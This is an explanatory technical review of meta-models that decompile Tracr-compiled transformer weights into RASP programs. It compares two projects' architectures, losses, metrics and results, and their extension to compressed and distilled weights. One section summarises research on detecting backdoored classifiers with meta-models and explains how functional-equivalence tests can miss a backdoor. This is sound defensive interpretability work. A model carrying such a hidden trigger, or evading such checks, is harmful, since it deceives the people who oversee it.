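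Baker wanted a training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) that ignores the order of lines. It would try every way of pairing predicted lines with target lines and keep the pairing with the smallest total error. He gave this up because 15 lines allow 15! pairings, about 1.3 trillion. However, known algorithms for this standard problem, called the assignment problem, find the best pairing without trying them all. The number of steps they take grows roughly with the cube of the number of lines, so 15 lines need a few thousand. Pairing alone would not have been enough, because the variable names in each line also depend on the order.

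He instead put every program into one fixed order. Alphabetical order would be the simplest choice, but it can turn one mistake into many. Suppose a program consists of an Aggregate, a Map and a SelectorWidth, and the meta-model mistakes the Aggregate for a SequenceMap:

| Position | Target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aggregate | Map |
| 2 | Map | SelectorWidth |
| 3 | SelectorWidth | SequenceMap |

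The meta-model got two of the three operations right, and all three positions count as wrong.

Baker's ordering by depth (distance from the input) limits the damage from a mistake. In the four-line program above, the Map and the Select have depth 1, SelectorWidth has depth 2 and SequenceMap has depth 3, so the order becomes Map, Select, SelectorWidth, SequenceMap. If the meta-model mistakes the SelectorWidth for an Aggregate, the wrong line still has depth 2 and the others stay where they are. But lines of equal depth can still change places after a mistake, and if the meta-model leaves out a line, every later line moves up and counts as wrong.

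The meta-model has to learn this order as well as the content. Baker found no ordering errors in the outputs he looked at. He had separately tested the format by training a transformer to compress a program into a much smaller vector and reconstruct it, which it did with 94% accuracy.

The loss compares the two listings line by line and slot by slot. For each slot, the network gives a probability to every option, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one (the cross-entropy). The loss for a line is the sum over its five slots:

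```
loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄ + ln p₅)
```

If the network gives the correct options in the second line of the histogram probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9, the loss is about 0.45. If it gives SelectorWidth only 0.1 and the other slots stay the same, the loss rises to about 2.65. The other four slots still count as correct, which is why Baker splits the line into segments.

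### Writing one token at a time or the whole program at once

Thurnherr's first decompiler was a plain MLP that produced all the code in a single pass. He trained it on 10,000 examples of a simplified task without Map or SequenceMap, and it worked a little. Someone then suggested he look at Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, which, like a decompiler, translates between two very different kinds of data.

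The meta-model has an encoder, which reads all the weight tokens, and a decoder, which writes the program one token at a time. For each new token, the decoder uses the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. Thurnherr and Riesen tuned the design on a single Nvidia GTX 3090 graphics card.

| Setting | Values tried | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the internal vectors | 512, 1,024, 2,024 | 512 |
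| Attention heads per layer | 4 to 16 | 16 |
| Encoder layers | 4 to 16 | 4 |
| Decoder layers | 4 to 16 | 4 |
| Hidden units in each MLP | 1,024, 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Dropout (share of values set to zero at random during training) | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |

Five of the six best values lie at the edge of the range tried, so an even shallower network might have done better. With standard layers, these settings give about 30 million parameters.

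Baker's networks are much larger. He compared three designs of language model, GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, found that only the number of parameters mattered, and settled on GPT-2. He removed the layers that handle text and trained the rest from scratch with 125, 377 and 774 million parameters. He chose the largest size for compiled weights once his dataset was big enough.

GPT-2 uses causal masking, so each position can use only the positions before it. Baker kept the masking and placed the program after the weights, in 17 final positions: a start mark, up to 15 lines and an end mark. Each position produces a complete line, and the network fills all 17 in one pass, so its prediction for line 8 cannot depend on its prediction for line 7.

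Generating the program in sequence helps when the weights allow more than one correct answer. For example, `SequenceMap(<, v1, v2)` and `SequenceMap(>, v2, v1)` compute the same thing. If a network assigns both equal probability and chooses every slot separately, it can output `<` with `v2, v1`, which reverses the comparison. A decoder that has already written `<` can choose the matching order of variables. It can also keep the order of lines consistent, which may be why Thurnherr and Riesen describe no fixed line order and Baker needed one.

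Baker expected that generating programs step by step would give more valid ones, but ran out of time to test it. He estimated that this would require one run of the network per output step. Causal masking could greatly reduce the computation, because the network could store its results for the weights and reuse them at each step.

### Different weights, same function

A meta-model for trained weights faces a further difficulty, which no choice of tokens removes. The hidden units of an MLP have no natural order. The network below has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, and each column of W1 belongs to one hidden unit:

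```
W1 = | 1  0   2 |      W2 = | 1 |
     | 0  1  −1 |           | 2 |
                            | 3 |
```

For the input x = [2, 1], the hidden units receive [2, 1, 3]. ReLU leaves these positive numbers alone, and the output is 2·1 + 1·2 + 3·3 = 13. Now swap the first and third units, which means swapping columns in W1 and the matching rows in W2:

```
W1 = |  2  0  1 |      W2 = | 3 |
     | −1  1  0 |           | 2 |
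                            | 1 |
```

The hidden units receive [3, 1, 2], and the output is 3·3 + 1·2 + 2·1 = 13 again. The two networks give the same output for every input, but their weights, flattened into lists of nine numbers, differ in six places.

The general rule uses a permutation matrix P, which reorders columns and whose transpose Pᵀ puts them back:

```
ReLU(x · W1 · P) · Pᵀ · W2 = ReLU(x · W1) · W2
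```

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, together with their weights and biases, doesn't change the function the network computes, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. A layer with *n* different units has *n*! equivalent orderings, which is 6 for three units and about 3.6 million for ten. Multiplying the counts for each layer gives the total for the network.

Attention adds more ways to change the weights without changing the function. A head's query and key matrices affect its output only through their product, W_QK, so doubling every query weight and halving every key weight has no effect. More generally, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the key matrix. The same is true of the value and output matrices. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) proves that, under mild conditions, these changes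 and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve an attention layer's function. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026) adds the symmetries of a complete language model, such as reordering the directions of the residual stream in every layer at once.

Compiled weights largely avoid all this because Tracr is deterministic. In the histogram model, for instance, the compiler always places the hidden units in the order of their cut-offs. The meta-model therefore sees only one of a vast number of possible arrangements for each program, and it can learn where to look. Ordinary training starts from random weights, so a useful unit can end up anywhere in its layer, and two runs on the same task will almost never produce the same arrangement. A meta-model trained only on Tracr's order would probably make errors on a compiled model whose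 hidden units had been shuffled, even though shuffling leaves the model's function unchanged. Neither decompiling project reports this test, which would be easy to run.

### Meta-models that respect the symmetries

A decompiler should produce the same program for every equivalent arrangement of the weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) calls this property invariance, meaning that transforming the input leaves the result unchanged. It uses the term equivariance when transforming the input changes the result in a corresponding, predictable way. A meta-model that labels each weight separately needs equivariance, because its labels should move with the weights.

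One way to approach invariance is to train on shuffled copies of the networks. Bau Lab tested this on 60,000 image classifiers, each trained to recognise one of 1,000 classes, with a meta-model that had to name the class from the weights. Without shuffled copies, the right class was among the meta-model's ten best guesses 47% of the time. Adding up to 400 shuffled copies of each classifier raised this to 86.2%.

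Shuffling a classifier's neurons without moving the matching weights destroys its function. When some classifiers were shuffled this way, the meta-model's accuracy fell, but it stayed far above chance when one layer was shuffled. The meta-model evidently relied in part on statistics that survive shuffling, and a decompiler could take the same shortcut.

Baker also wanted to add shuffled copies of the transformers, but in 2023 he knew of no published method for doing this and had no time to develop one. The symmetries worked out since then would now make it possible, although no finite number of copies can cover the continuous symmetries in attention.

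The alternative is to build the symmetry into the meta-model. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) points out that plain attention over individual weights, without positions, treats all rearrangements of the weights as equivalent, including those that change what the base model does. The paper instead uses an attention layer that respects only reorderings of neurons, though it needs more computation than simpler layers of this kind. The decompilers have the opposite problem, because their tokens have fixed positions and so respect no reordering.

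Tran and colleagues built layers that respect the symmetries of attention, but each meta-model works with only one base architecture. Their approach therefore can't be used for decompiling, where the number of layers in the base model varies from program to program.

Wolanowsky and colleagues turn the base model into a graph. Each neuron or residual-stream direction becomes a node, and each weight becomes an edge between two nodes. Extra edges without weights connect nodes that must be reordered together, such as the same direction in successive layers, and an extra node for each attention head groups that head's parts. A graph neural network passes information along the edges. It does not use the order of the nodes, so reordering the neurons cannot affect its result. It also accepts base models of any depth and width.

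They built two versions. One stores the products of the attention matrices on the edges, which covers all the symmetries in their list but takes more memory. With 512 directions and 64 dimensions per head, for example, the query and key matrices contain 65,536 weights, while their product has 262,144 entries. The other version keeps one edge per weight and covers only reorderings. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) also covers only reorderings, while *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) loosens the strict rule for individual weights to allow more flexible designs.

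Wolanowsky and colleagues tested their networks on small language models. In one task, the meta-model estimated what share of a model's training text came from Shakespeare, from children's stories and from Wikipedia. An MLP that read all the weights as one long list had an error (KL divergence) of 0.264, where 0 is perfect, and augmented training data did not help it. Both graph versions had an error of about 0.124. On detecting whether a model had been fine-tuned, the MLP did no better than chance, while the two graph versions were right about 85% and 86% of the time.

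These results show that a plain list of trained weights is a poor input for an MLP. They are weaker evidence about the decompilers, because the comparison included no transformer with one token per matrix, the outputs were a few numbers or labels rather than a program, and the base models had at most about five million parameters.

Wolanowsky and colleagues treat two language models as equivalent if they differ only in how they number their vocabulary, which is too broad a symmetry for decompiling. It is harmless for the histogram program, which treats all letters alike. But a network with this symmetry could not distinguish a program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens from one that computes the fraction of "y" tokens, and a test such as `tokens < 3` would lose its meaning. A decompiler built on these graphs would have to label the vocabulary nodes so that it can tell tokens apart while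 still ignoring the order of the neurons.

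## Scoring the recovered programs, and the results on unseen ones

To test a decompiler, researchers run it on the weights of held-out programs and compare its output with the source programs, which they know. Thurnherr and Riesen use four measures:

- Token accuracy is the share of program tokens that match the source program, position by position.
- Exact match means that every token matches.
- An output compiles if it is valid RASP code that runs without errors.
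- Functional equivalence means that the recovered program returns the same results as the source program on all tested inputs.

Baker reports only token accuracy and exact match.

A short example shows how the four differ. The program below counts how often each letter occurs, then takes the absolute value of the count. Random generators often add useless steps like this one.

```
v1 = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
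v2 = SelectorWidth(v1)
v3 = Map(abs, v2)
```

With four tokens per line, the program has 12 tokens. Each faulty output in the table has exactly one wrong token.

| Change from the source program | Token accuracy | Exact match | Compiles | Result for "hello" | Functionally equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Yes | Yes | [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] | Yes |
| `abs` becomes "x if x is above 0, else 0" | 92% | No | Yes | [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] | Yes |
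| `==` becomes `!=` | 92% | No | Yes | [4, 4, 3, 3, 4] | No |
| `v1` becomes `tokens` in line 2 | 92% | No | No | No result | No |

The change to `abs` comes from Thurnherr and Riesen's results. The two functions return the same output because a count is never negative, but exact match still rejects this correct decompilation. A correct program, a wrong program and a program that does not run all get the same token accuracy, 92%.

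Token accuracy also counts tokens that are trivial to predict. Three of the 12 tokens above are "empty" because SelectorWidth and Map take fewer than three inputs. A meta-model that identified the three operations but got every function and variable wrong would still score 50%. Thurnherr and Riesen concede that the practical value of token accuracy is unclear, but they think a mostly correct program could reveal useful features, such as how information flows through the network.

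### Decoding with and without the true program

Thurnherr and Riesen ran the decoder in two modes on their 1,000 test programs, some of which may duplicate training programs. With the true prefix, the decoder receives the correct program up to the current token and predicts only the next one. When writing on its own, it receives the tokens it has already produced, including any wrong ones.

| | With the true prefix | Writing on its own |
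|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent | 41% | 73% |

It may seem odd that a decoder with access to part of the correct answer produces worse programs. A program with two independent lines shows the reason:

```
v1 = Map(f, indices)
v2 = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
v3 = SelectorWidth(v2)
v4 = SequenceMap(+, v1, v3)
```

The Map and the Select do not depend on each other, so the weights do not determine which came first in the listing. Suppose the decoder gives Select the higher probability as the first token. If it is given the true prefix at each step, it outputs Select, then receives Map as the correct first token and completes the line for a Map. The resulting line, "Select, f, indices, empty", is not valid RASP. If the decoder gets everything else right, the program has 15 of 16 tokens correct but does not run.

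When the decoder writes on its own, it continues from the Select it has just produced:

```
v1 = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
v2 = Map(f, indices)
v3 = SelectorWidth(v1)
v4 = SequenceMap(+, v2, v3)
```

This program always returns the same results as the source, although only 6 of its 16 tokens match. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest the same general explanation for their results, that a decoder with access to its own earlier lines can keep later lines consistent with them.

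Only the second mode measures decompilation, because someone who wants to decompile a network does not have its program and cannot supply the true prefix. Predicting the next token of a known program is useful for training, because the meta-model can process all the positions in one pass, but the assembled output combines predictions that were each made from a different beginning. Thurnherr and Riesen nevertheless chose their model's settings by token accuracy on the validation programs. If they measured it with the true prefix, as "validation" usually implies, different settings might have given more working programs.

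In the second mode, about 260 of the 1,000 test outputs were identical to the source, 470 differed in text but behaved the same, 180 ran but gave different results, and 90 did not run. About four in five of the programs that ran were therefore correct. With 1,000 test programs, chance could shift each group's percentage by up to about three points in either direction.

The paper's abstract reports more than 30% exact reproduction and more than 70% functional equivalence, but these figures come from different modes, each chosen from the mode where it is higher. When the decompiler writes on its own, exact reproduction is 26% and functional equivalence is 73%.

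The fall in exact matches from 30% to 26% is harder to explain. If the decoder always picks the most probable token, it must produce the same number of exact matches whether it is given the true prefix or its own output, because the two are identical as long as every token so far is correct. The four-point difference suggests that the decoder sampled its tokens according to their probabilities, or that the two runs differed in some other way. Thurnherr and Riesen do not describe how the decoder chose its tokens. If it sampled them, picking the most probable token each time might raise the scores a little.

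### Three quarters of the tokens and almost no whole programs

Baker's network predicts every line of a program in one pass, without being given any of it, so his scores do measure decompilation. His best model, with 774 million parameters, predicted 73.04% of tokens correctly on the validation programs. It reproduced only 0.3% or 0.4% of programs exactly (the thesis gives both figures).

Baker also tracked how many validation programs passed certain levels of token accuracy.

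| At least this share of tokens correct | Share of validation programs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 0.3% to 0.4% |

If every token had an independent 73% chance of being correct, a ten-line program of 50 tokens would be entirely correct about once in seven million attempts. The meta-model recovered about one program in 250 perfectly, so it must be much more accurate on some programs, probably the short ones, than on others.

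Exact match also revealed signs of overfitting that the loss had mostly hidden. Baker had enlarged his dataset until the validation loss stayed close to the training loss, yet the model reproduced about 10% of the training programs exactly, some 30 times the rate for validation programs. The share of training programs with at least 90% of tokens correct was still rising when training ended, while all the validation curves had flattened. Baker concluded that the model was overfitting, so he added random noise to the weights and raised the dropout on the inputs from 5% to 30%. This reduced the overfitting but did not noticeably improve the scores, and he suggested that the task needed either a larger network or more data.

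A 10% rate on programs the network saw in training is already low. One reason may be that some programs cannot be recovered exactly from their weights.

### Maps hidden in a shared MLP

The most common serious error in Baker's results was a missing Map. In the example he describes as typical, the meta-model left out three Maps at the same depth as Aggregates.

If a Map and another operation in the same layer both need an MLP, Tracr joins their hidden units into one MLP. Write A and C for the first and second weight matrices of the Map, and B and D for those of the other operation. Leaving out biases, the joint MLP is

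```
W1 = | A  B |        W2 = | C |
                          | D |

ReLU(x · W1) · W2 = ReLU(x · A) · C + ReLU(x · B) · D
```

The two operations do not interfere, because each writes to its own directions in the residual stream. The weights therefore still contain what a decompiler needs to separate the operations, but it has to work out which hidden units belong to which. Baker's encoding makes this hard. If his code flattens W1 row by row, each row contributes a piece of A followed by a piece of B, which scatters the Map's weights through a token that does not include the matrix's shape.

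In Baker's models, an Aggregate consists of an attention head and an MLP. When a Map runs in parallel with it, the two share the MLP. The attention head is evidence of the Aggregate, but the Map appears only in the MLP, so predicting the Aggregate alone is a natural mistake.

The same example also has two consecutive Maps where the meta-model wrote only one. Tracr merges consecutive Maps, so adding 1 to a number and then testing whether the result is below 3 becomes a single test of whether the number is below 2. If that happened here, no decompiler could find two Maps in the weights, and a single Map with the combined function would be correct. Token accuracy would still count it as a mistake.

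Baker described the faults in a sample of 12 predictions, whose token accuracy ranged from 35% to 98%. The best had the right operations but a wrong variable or function, while the worst had missing, extra or misidentified operations. One prediction scored 60%, though its only listed fault was a missing Map. An omission shifts every later line, so a program with all but one line recovered can score only 60%.

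The meta-model also often found a Map correctly but chose the wrong function for it. Baker attributed this to the logical similarity of functions such as "less than" and "less than or equal to". Some of these errors must have been harmless, since many comparisons give the same table over a small range of values. He did not run the recovered programs, so the number of harmless errors is unknown.

### Two results of 73% that measure different things

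Both projects happen to report a headline figure of 73%, but they measure different things. Thurnherr and Riesen's 73% is the share of programs that behave correctly. Baker's is the share of tokens that are correct, and fewer than 1% of the programs match exactly. The histogram example with `!=` in place of `==` has most of its tokens right but gives a wrong answer at every position, so a token accuracy of 73% is a poor guide to how many programs work.

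Token accuracy cannot serve as the common measure either. Thurnherr and Riesen report that about 85% of their test programs had at least 90% of tokens correct, and that none fell below 68%. Together with the 30% of exact matches, this implies an average of at least about 90%. But they measured accuracy with the decoder given the true prefix. If it leaves out a line, it still receives that line from the true program and continues from the right place, whereas in Baker's setting the omission spoils all the lines that follow.

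Exact match is the closest the two projects have to a shared measure. The rate is about 26% in one and 0.4% in the other, but the projects differ in too many ways to say what causes the gap.

| | Thurnherr and Riesen | Baker | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | One token at a time, from its own output | All lines in one pass | Baker's lines may contradict one another |
| Program length | 5 to 12 lines | Up to 15 lines | Longer programs have more chances to go wrong |
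| Tokens per line | 4 | 5, including the returned variable | Baker's exact match needs more tokens right |
| Test programs | 1,000, generated separately | The validation set used to choose the model size | Baker's scores are slightly too favourable |
| Programs removed | More than two SequenceMaps, or failed checks | Slow compilations | The remaining programs differ in kind |
| Meta-model size | About 30 million parameters | 774 million parameters | Should favour Baker |

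Most of these differences make Baker's task harder. Network size favors Baker, but the smaller network did much better, so size alone does not explain the gap. Writing the program token by token may be the most important difference. Training one project's network on the other's data would help settle this, but neither project did so.

### Langosco's paper and its overlap with the thesis

Baker's thesis was part of a larger effort. He also co-wrote *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* with Lauro Langosco, Neel Alex, David Quarel, Herbie Bradley and David Krueger, and the thesis's title page lists Langosco, Bradley and Krueger as his supervisors. According to Bau Lab, besides the backdoor detector, the paper presents a decompiler for compiled Tracr models, which is also the subject of the thesis. *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and Field, 2024) builds on this paper.

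Neither Bau Lab nor Costarelli and colleagues give a score for the recovered programs. The paper and the thesis share a task and a group of authors, so the paper very probably grew out of the same work. Its decompiler should not count as independent confirmation of Baker's results, or as a third project alongside Baker's and Thurnherr and Riesen's.

Langosco, Alex and the same four coauthors also published the backdoor work separately, as *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*. They trained a meta-model on about 4,000 small image classifiers, some clean and some containing a backdoor. A backdoor makes a classifier give a wrong label whenever the image contains a trigger that the attacker chose. The meta-model detected backdoors with more than 99% accuracy when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers. They claim only "some success" on other kinds of trigger.

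Accuracy is easy to interpret in backdoor detection because each answer is yes or no. Costarelli and colleagues, who use "meta-model" to mean a network that reads another model's activations instead of its weights, balance their data so that "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, and random guessing would score 50%. Scores for recovered programs have no such ready-made baseline.

### The floor under functional equivalence

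The floor depends on how many test programs return the same output for every input, as many of Baker's do. Constant outputs are easy to match, so when Baker later trained copies of compiled models, he compared internal values as well as outputs. Thurnherr and Riesen do not report how many of their programs have constant output.

Constant programs could raise the score substantially. If 20% of the test programs are constant and the decompiler matches all of them, it needs to get only 66% of the others right to reach 73% overall. If 40% are constant, it needs to get only 55% of the others right.

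Sampled inputs can also miss a difference between two programs. Thurnherr and Riesen used 1,000 input sequences to look for programs in their dataset that had the same function. If they tested the decompiler's output the same way, a program that was wrong on one input in a thousand would have passed about 37% of the time.

Testing a recovered program on random inputs can make a wrong program look correct. For example, Sun and Toneva used the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Only one in 2,756 lists of ten numbers between 1 and 10 is a permutation, so a program that always outputs "no" would agree with a correct one on all of 1,000 random lists about 70% of the time. The test inputs should therefore include plenty of cases with each possible answer. For short sequences over a small vocabulary, such as the 3,125 sequences of length five over five letters,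 researchers can try every input.

Bau Lab argues that interpretability methods that rely on example data can miss behaviour that depends on rare combinations of inputs, and that reading the weights could in theory reveal it. A decompiler that missed a backdoor, for example, would still pass a test on random inputs, so tests of functional equivalence are least reliable for the kind of behaviour a decompiler would be most useful for finding.

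### Checking a program by compiling it again

Compiled weights allow a stricter check that needs neither sampled inputs nor the source program. Tracr is deterministic, so a researcher can compile the recovered program P′ and compare the result with the original weights θ:

```
C(P′) = θ
```

If the two are the same, P′ is a complete and correct decompilation for this compiler. The `abs` example should pass, because both functions give the same lookup table over the possible counts. A program that uses a different algorithm fails even if its outputs are always right. The comparison has to ignore the order of attention heads and directions, because Tracr may order them differently when the same operations are listed in a different order.

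Neither project reports checking whether a recovered program compiles to the original weights. This check would be less strict than exact match, which rejects too many correct programs, and stricter than functional equivalence, which accepts too many incorrect ones. It would also make an unreliable decompiler more useful. Most programs compile in less than a second, so the decompiler could write dozens of candidates and keep one that reproduces the weights.

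The check does not work for a trained network, because no compiler produced its weights. A researcher can run the recovered program and the network on the same inputs, but even if their outputs match, the two may compute them differently.

### Equal outputs from different steps

The two programs below both report, for each letter, how many positions hold a different letter. Program A counts them directly:

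```
v1 = Select(tokens, tokens, !=)
d  = SelectorWidth(v1)
```

Program B counts the positions that hold the same letter and subtracts that number from the length of the sequence:

```
v1   = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
same = SelectorWidth(v1)
v2   = Select(tokens, tokens, true)
n    = SelectorWidth(v2)
d    = SequenceMap(−, n, same)
```

Programs A and B both return [4, 4, 3, 3, 4] for "hello", and they agree on every other input too. If a transformer runs A and a decompiler returns B, then B would pass a test on all possible inputs, even though the transformer never computes `same` or `n`.

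An interchange intervention can expose the error. We replace an internal value in one run with the value from a run on a different input, then check whether the output changes as the program predicts. This is a form of activation patching, which Costarelli and colleagues describe as reading or changing specific activations inside a model. A test of `same` at the first position would go as follows.

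1. Run program B on "hello". At the first position, `same` is 1, `n` is 5 and the output is 4.
2. Run it on "aab". At the first position, `same` is 2, `n` is 3 and the output is 1.
3. Run it on "hello" again, but set `same` to 2 at the first position. The program now returns 5 − 2 = 3.
4. Carry out the corresponding swap in the transformer. Record the value that supposedly represents `same` during the run on "aab", insert it into the run on "hello" and read the output.

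If the transformer worked like program B, it would return 3. But it runs program A, and none of its variables holds the number of equal letters. Replacing its count of different letters changes the output to 1. Replacing the letter "h" with "a" at that position leaves the output at 4, because "a" also differs from the other four letters. No replacement of a variable gives 3, so program B is the wrong description.

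A full test repeats this for every variable in the recovered program and for many pairs of inputs. The score is the share of swaps for which the program and the transformer give the same output. The inputs in a pair must differ in the variable being tested, because swapping in an identical value changes nothing and the two agree automatically. As with functional equivalence, the test is weak for programs with constant output. If the final step ignores its input, no swap before that step has any effect, so a wrong program can agree with the transformer on all of those swaps.

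The researcher also has to know where in the transformer to make the swap. A recovered program names its variables but not their locations, and neither Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler nor Baker's outputs those locations. In compiled weights, each variable has its own directions, which a researcher can try one at a time. Finding a variable is a research problem in itself in trained weights, where it may be spread over many directions that also carry other information.

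Researchers can also use the idea to train a network instead of testing one. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes a 2022 method that forces a model to encode the variables in a given graph and trains it to follow the causal relations between them. Like a compiled network, the resulting network has a known program and a known location for each variable, but its weights are set by gradient descent.

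## Moving from compiled weights to trained weights

Compiled weights are unusually easy to read. A transformer trained by gradient descent differs from a compiled one in at least four ways, and each removes a regularity that a decompiler for compiled weights can rely on.

Compiled and trained weights differ most visibly in density. Thurnherr and Riesen describe compiled weights as very sparse, apart from certain structured elements, and trained weights as dense and unstructured. In *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr calls trained matrices messy and almost random, and gives this as one reason not to expect his decompiler, or perhaps even the technique, to work on them. A zero in a compiled matrix shows that a block ignores a direction. Trained matrices contain hardly any exact zeros, so a decompiler has to work out which small weights matter.

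Trained networks can also store more features than they have directions, which researchers call superposition. Tracr gives every value its own direction, so three letters take up three directions. Two directions are enough if the letters point 120 degrees apart:

```
a → [ 1.00,  0.00]
b → [−0.50,  0.87]
c → [−0.50, −0.87]
```

To find out which letter is present, a block takes the dot product of the stored vector with each of these three vectors. For "b" the results are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If "a" and "b" were both present, the stored vector would be [0.50, 0.87] and the results 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so "a" and "b" would each appear at half strength. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. It also means that no single direction stands for a letter.

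The order of the hidden units, which Tracr fixes, is arbitrary in trained weights.

Finally, nearly all real transformers include layer normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, usually just before a block reads the vector. This removes the vector's overall size, so [3, 1, 0, 0] and [6, 2, 0, 0] both become roughly [1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82]. The compiled histogram program relies on exact sizes because its MLP uses fixed cut-offs to distinguish 1/2 from 1/3. With layer normalisation, the value reaching the MLP would also depend on everything else in the residual stream.

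Baker built two kinds of network that lie between the extremes. He called the second kind "natural"; the table calls it distilled.

| | Compiled | Compressed | Distilled | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Tracr | Tracr, plus one trained matrix | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
| Superposition in the residual stream | No | Yes | Possible | Expected |
| Order of hidden units | Fixed | Fixed | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
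| Layer normalisation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Nearly always present |
| What determines each block's output | The program | The program | A compiled teacher model | Only the task |

### Compression with a single trained matrix

Lindner and colleagues introduced compression to study superposition in models that run a known program. They add a matrix W with D rows and d columns, where D is the size of Tracr's residual stream and d is a smaller size. The blocks stay exactly as Tracr compiled them. Before a block reads, the model expands the small stream r to full size. After the block has computed its output y, the model squeezes y and adds it to r:

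```
read:    x = r · Wᵀ
write:   r ← r + y · W
```

The three vectors for "a", "b" and "c" above are the rows of such a matrix, with D = 3 and d = 2. Squeezing a vector and expanding it again multiplies it by W·Wᵀ, which in this example is

```
W·Wᵀ = |  1    −0.5  −0.5 |
       | −0.5   1    −0.5 |
       | −0.5  −0.5   1   |
```

The diagonal keeps each value and the other entries are interference. Training adjusts only W, to keep the interference from disturbing the computation. The loss compares the compressed model f̂ with the original f on each input x:

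```
L(W, x)  = L_out + L_layer
L_out    = loss(f(x), f̂(x))
L_layer  = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))²
```

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of block i in the original model and ĥᵢ(x) is the output of the same block in the compressed model, both at full size. The layer term trains the compressed model to follow the same steps as the original, and the output term trains it to give the same answer. Lindner and colleagues found that compressed models drop features the program does not need and put less important ones in superposition. In the histogram program, for example, W could drop the `indices` directions without harm.

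Lindner and colleagues did not release their compression code, so Baker wrote his own. He set d to half of D and at first left out the output term, because he expected a model that copies every block to also copy the answer. The table shows the share of outputs that matched the original model's, averaged over randomly generated programs.

| Loss | Inputs during training | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
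|---|---|---|---|
| Layer term only | Real tokens | 70.5% | 45.2 |
| Layer term only | Random vectors | 61.1% | 43.1 |
| Layer and output terms | Real tokens | 97.8% | 4.4 |
| Layer and output terms | Random vectors | 63.9% | 38.1 |
| Layer term on random vectors, output term on real tokens | Both | 87% | 20 |

A standard deviation of 45 points around a mean of 70% is close to the largest possible, so almost every model in the first row must have been either nearly perfect or nearly useless. Baker traced the failures to the directions that hold the program's answer. No later block reads these directions, so the layer term alone does not penalize W for discarding them. W kept them when he added the output term.

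Baker tried random vectors because real tokens are one-hot and activate only a small part of the network at each step. When the correct W was the identity matrix, training on real tokens left W noisy, while training on random vectors recovered the identity. He therefore chose the combination in the last row as the best overall, although the third row has a higher mean. Over 60% of the models in the last row matched the original perfectly. The failed models had a high loss throughout training, so a script could stop them early.

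Baker kept only models with more than 90% accuracy and a loss below 0.05. He added the second condition because many of his programs have constant output. The thresholds still let in some models that get up to one output in ten wrong, so their labels are not quite right.

### Folding the matrix into the weights

At this point W is a separate object, which would give a decompiler an easy clue. Baker removes it by multiplying it into the neighbouring weights, which works because reading and writing are both linear. For an MLP with weights W1 and W2 and biases b1 and b2:

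```
before:  ReLU(r·Wᵀ·W1 + b1)·W2·W + b2·W
after:   ReLU(r·(Wᵀ·W1) + b1)·(W2·W) + (b2·W)
```

Each bracket becomes one matrix or vector. The query, key and value matrices of an attention head absorb Wᵀ in the same way, and its output matrix absorbs W. The algorithm printed in the thesis also multiplies b1 by the decompression matrix, which must be a slip, since b1 has one entry per hidden unit and never enters the residual stream. Baker's explanation in the text leaves b1 unchanged, and he checked numerically that the two forms give equal outputs. The initial compression of the input does not belong to any block, so he treats it as part of the input representation.

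Folding spreads out the weights. Suppose a hidden unit reads only "b", so its column in W1 is [0, 1, 0]. After folding, the column is [−0.50, 0.87], with no zeros. But a block that does nothing has all-zero weights, which stay zero when multiplied by W. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) criticises linear compression for leaving the model's structure unchanged, including its all-zero components.

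The compressed weights also depend on more than the program. If R is any rotation of the small stream, W·R works exactly as well as W:

```
(W·R)·(W·R)ᵀ = W·R·Rᵀ·Wᵀ = W·Wᵀ
```

Every block reads the same values and the loss is unchanged, but the folded weights are different. After a quarter turn, the unit that reads "b" has the weights [−0.87, −0.50] instead of [−0.50, 0.87]. Each program now has infinitely many equally good sets of weights, and the starting point of training determines which set it produces.

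### Training every weight from a random start

For distillation, Baker uses the architecture of the compressed model and the same loss, but initializes all the weights randomly and trains them. The compiled model acts as the teacher and the new model as the student. He found that the settings he had developed for compression worked well without changes.

The layer term now matters much more. In the histogram program, the teacher's MLP maps 1/2 to the direction `hist:1` and 1/3 to `hist:2`. The student must produce the same outputs from the same inputs at the same block, but its hidden units can be arranged in any way. They don't have to follow the order of the cut-offs or be paired as they are in Tracr.

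Both kinds of network cost far more than compiled ones.

| | Compiled | Compressed | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | About 900,000 | 150,000 | 71,000 |
| Processor time per network | About 0.2 seconds | 8 to 10 minutes | About 4 minutes, or 10 |
| Total processor time | About 50 hours | 20,000 to 25,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Meta-model | 774 million parameters | 377 million | 377 million |

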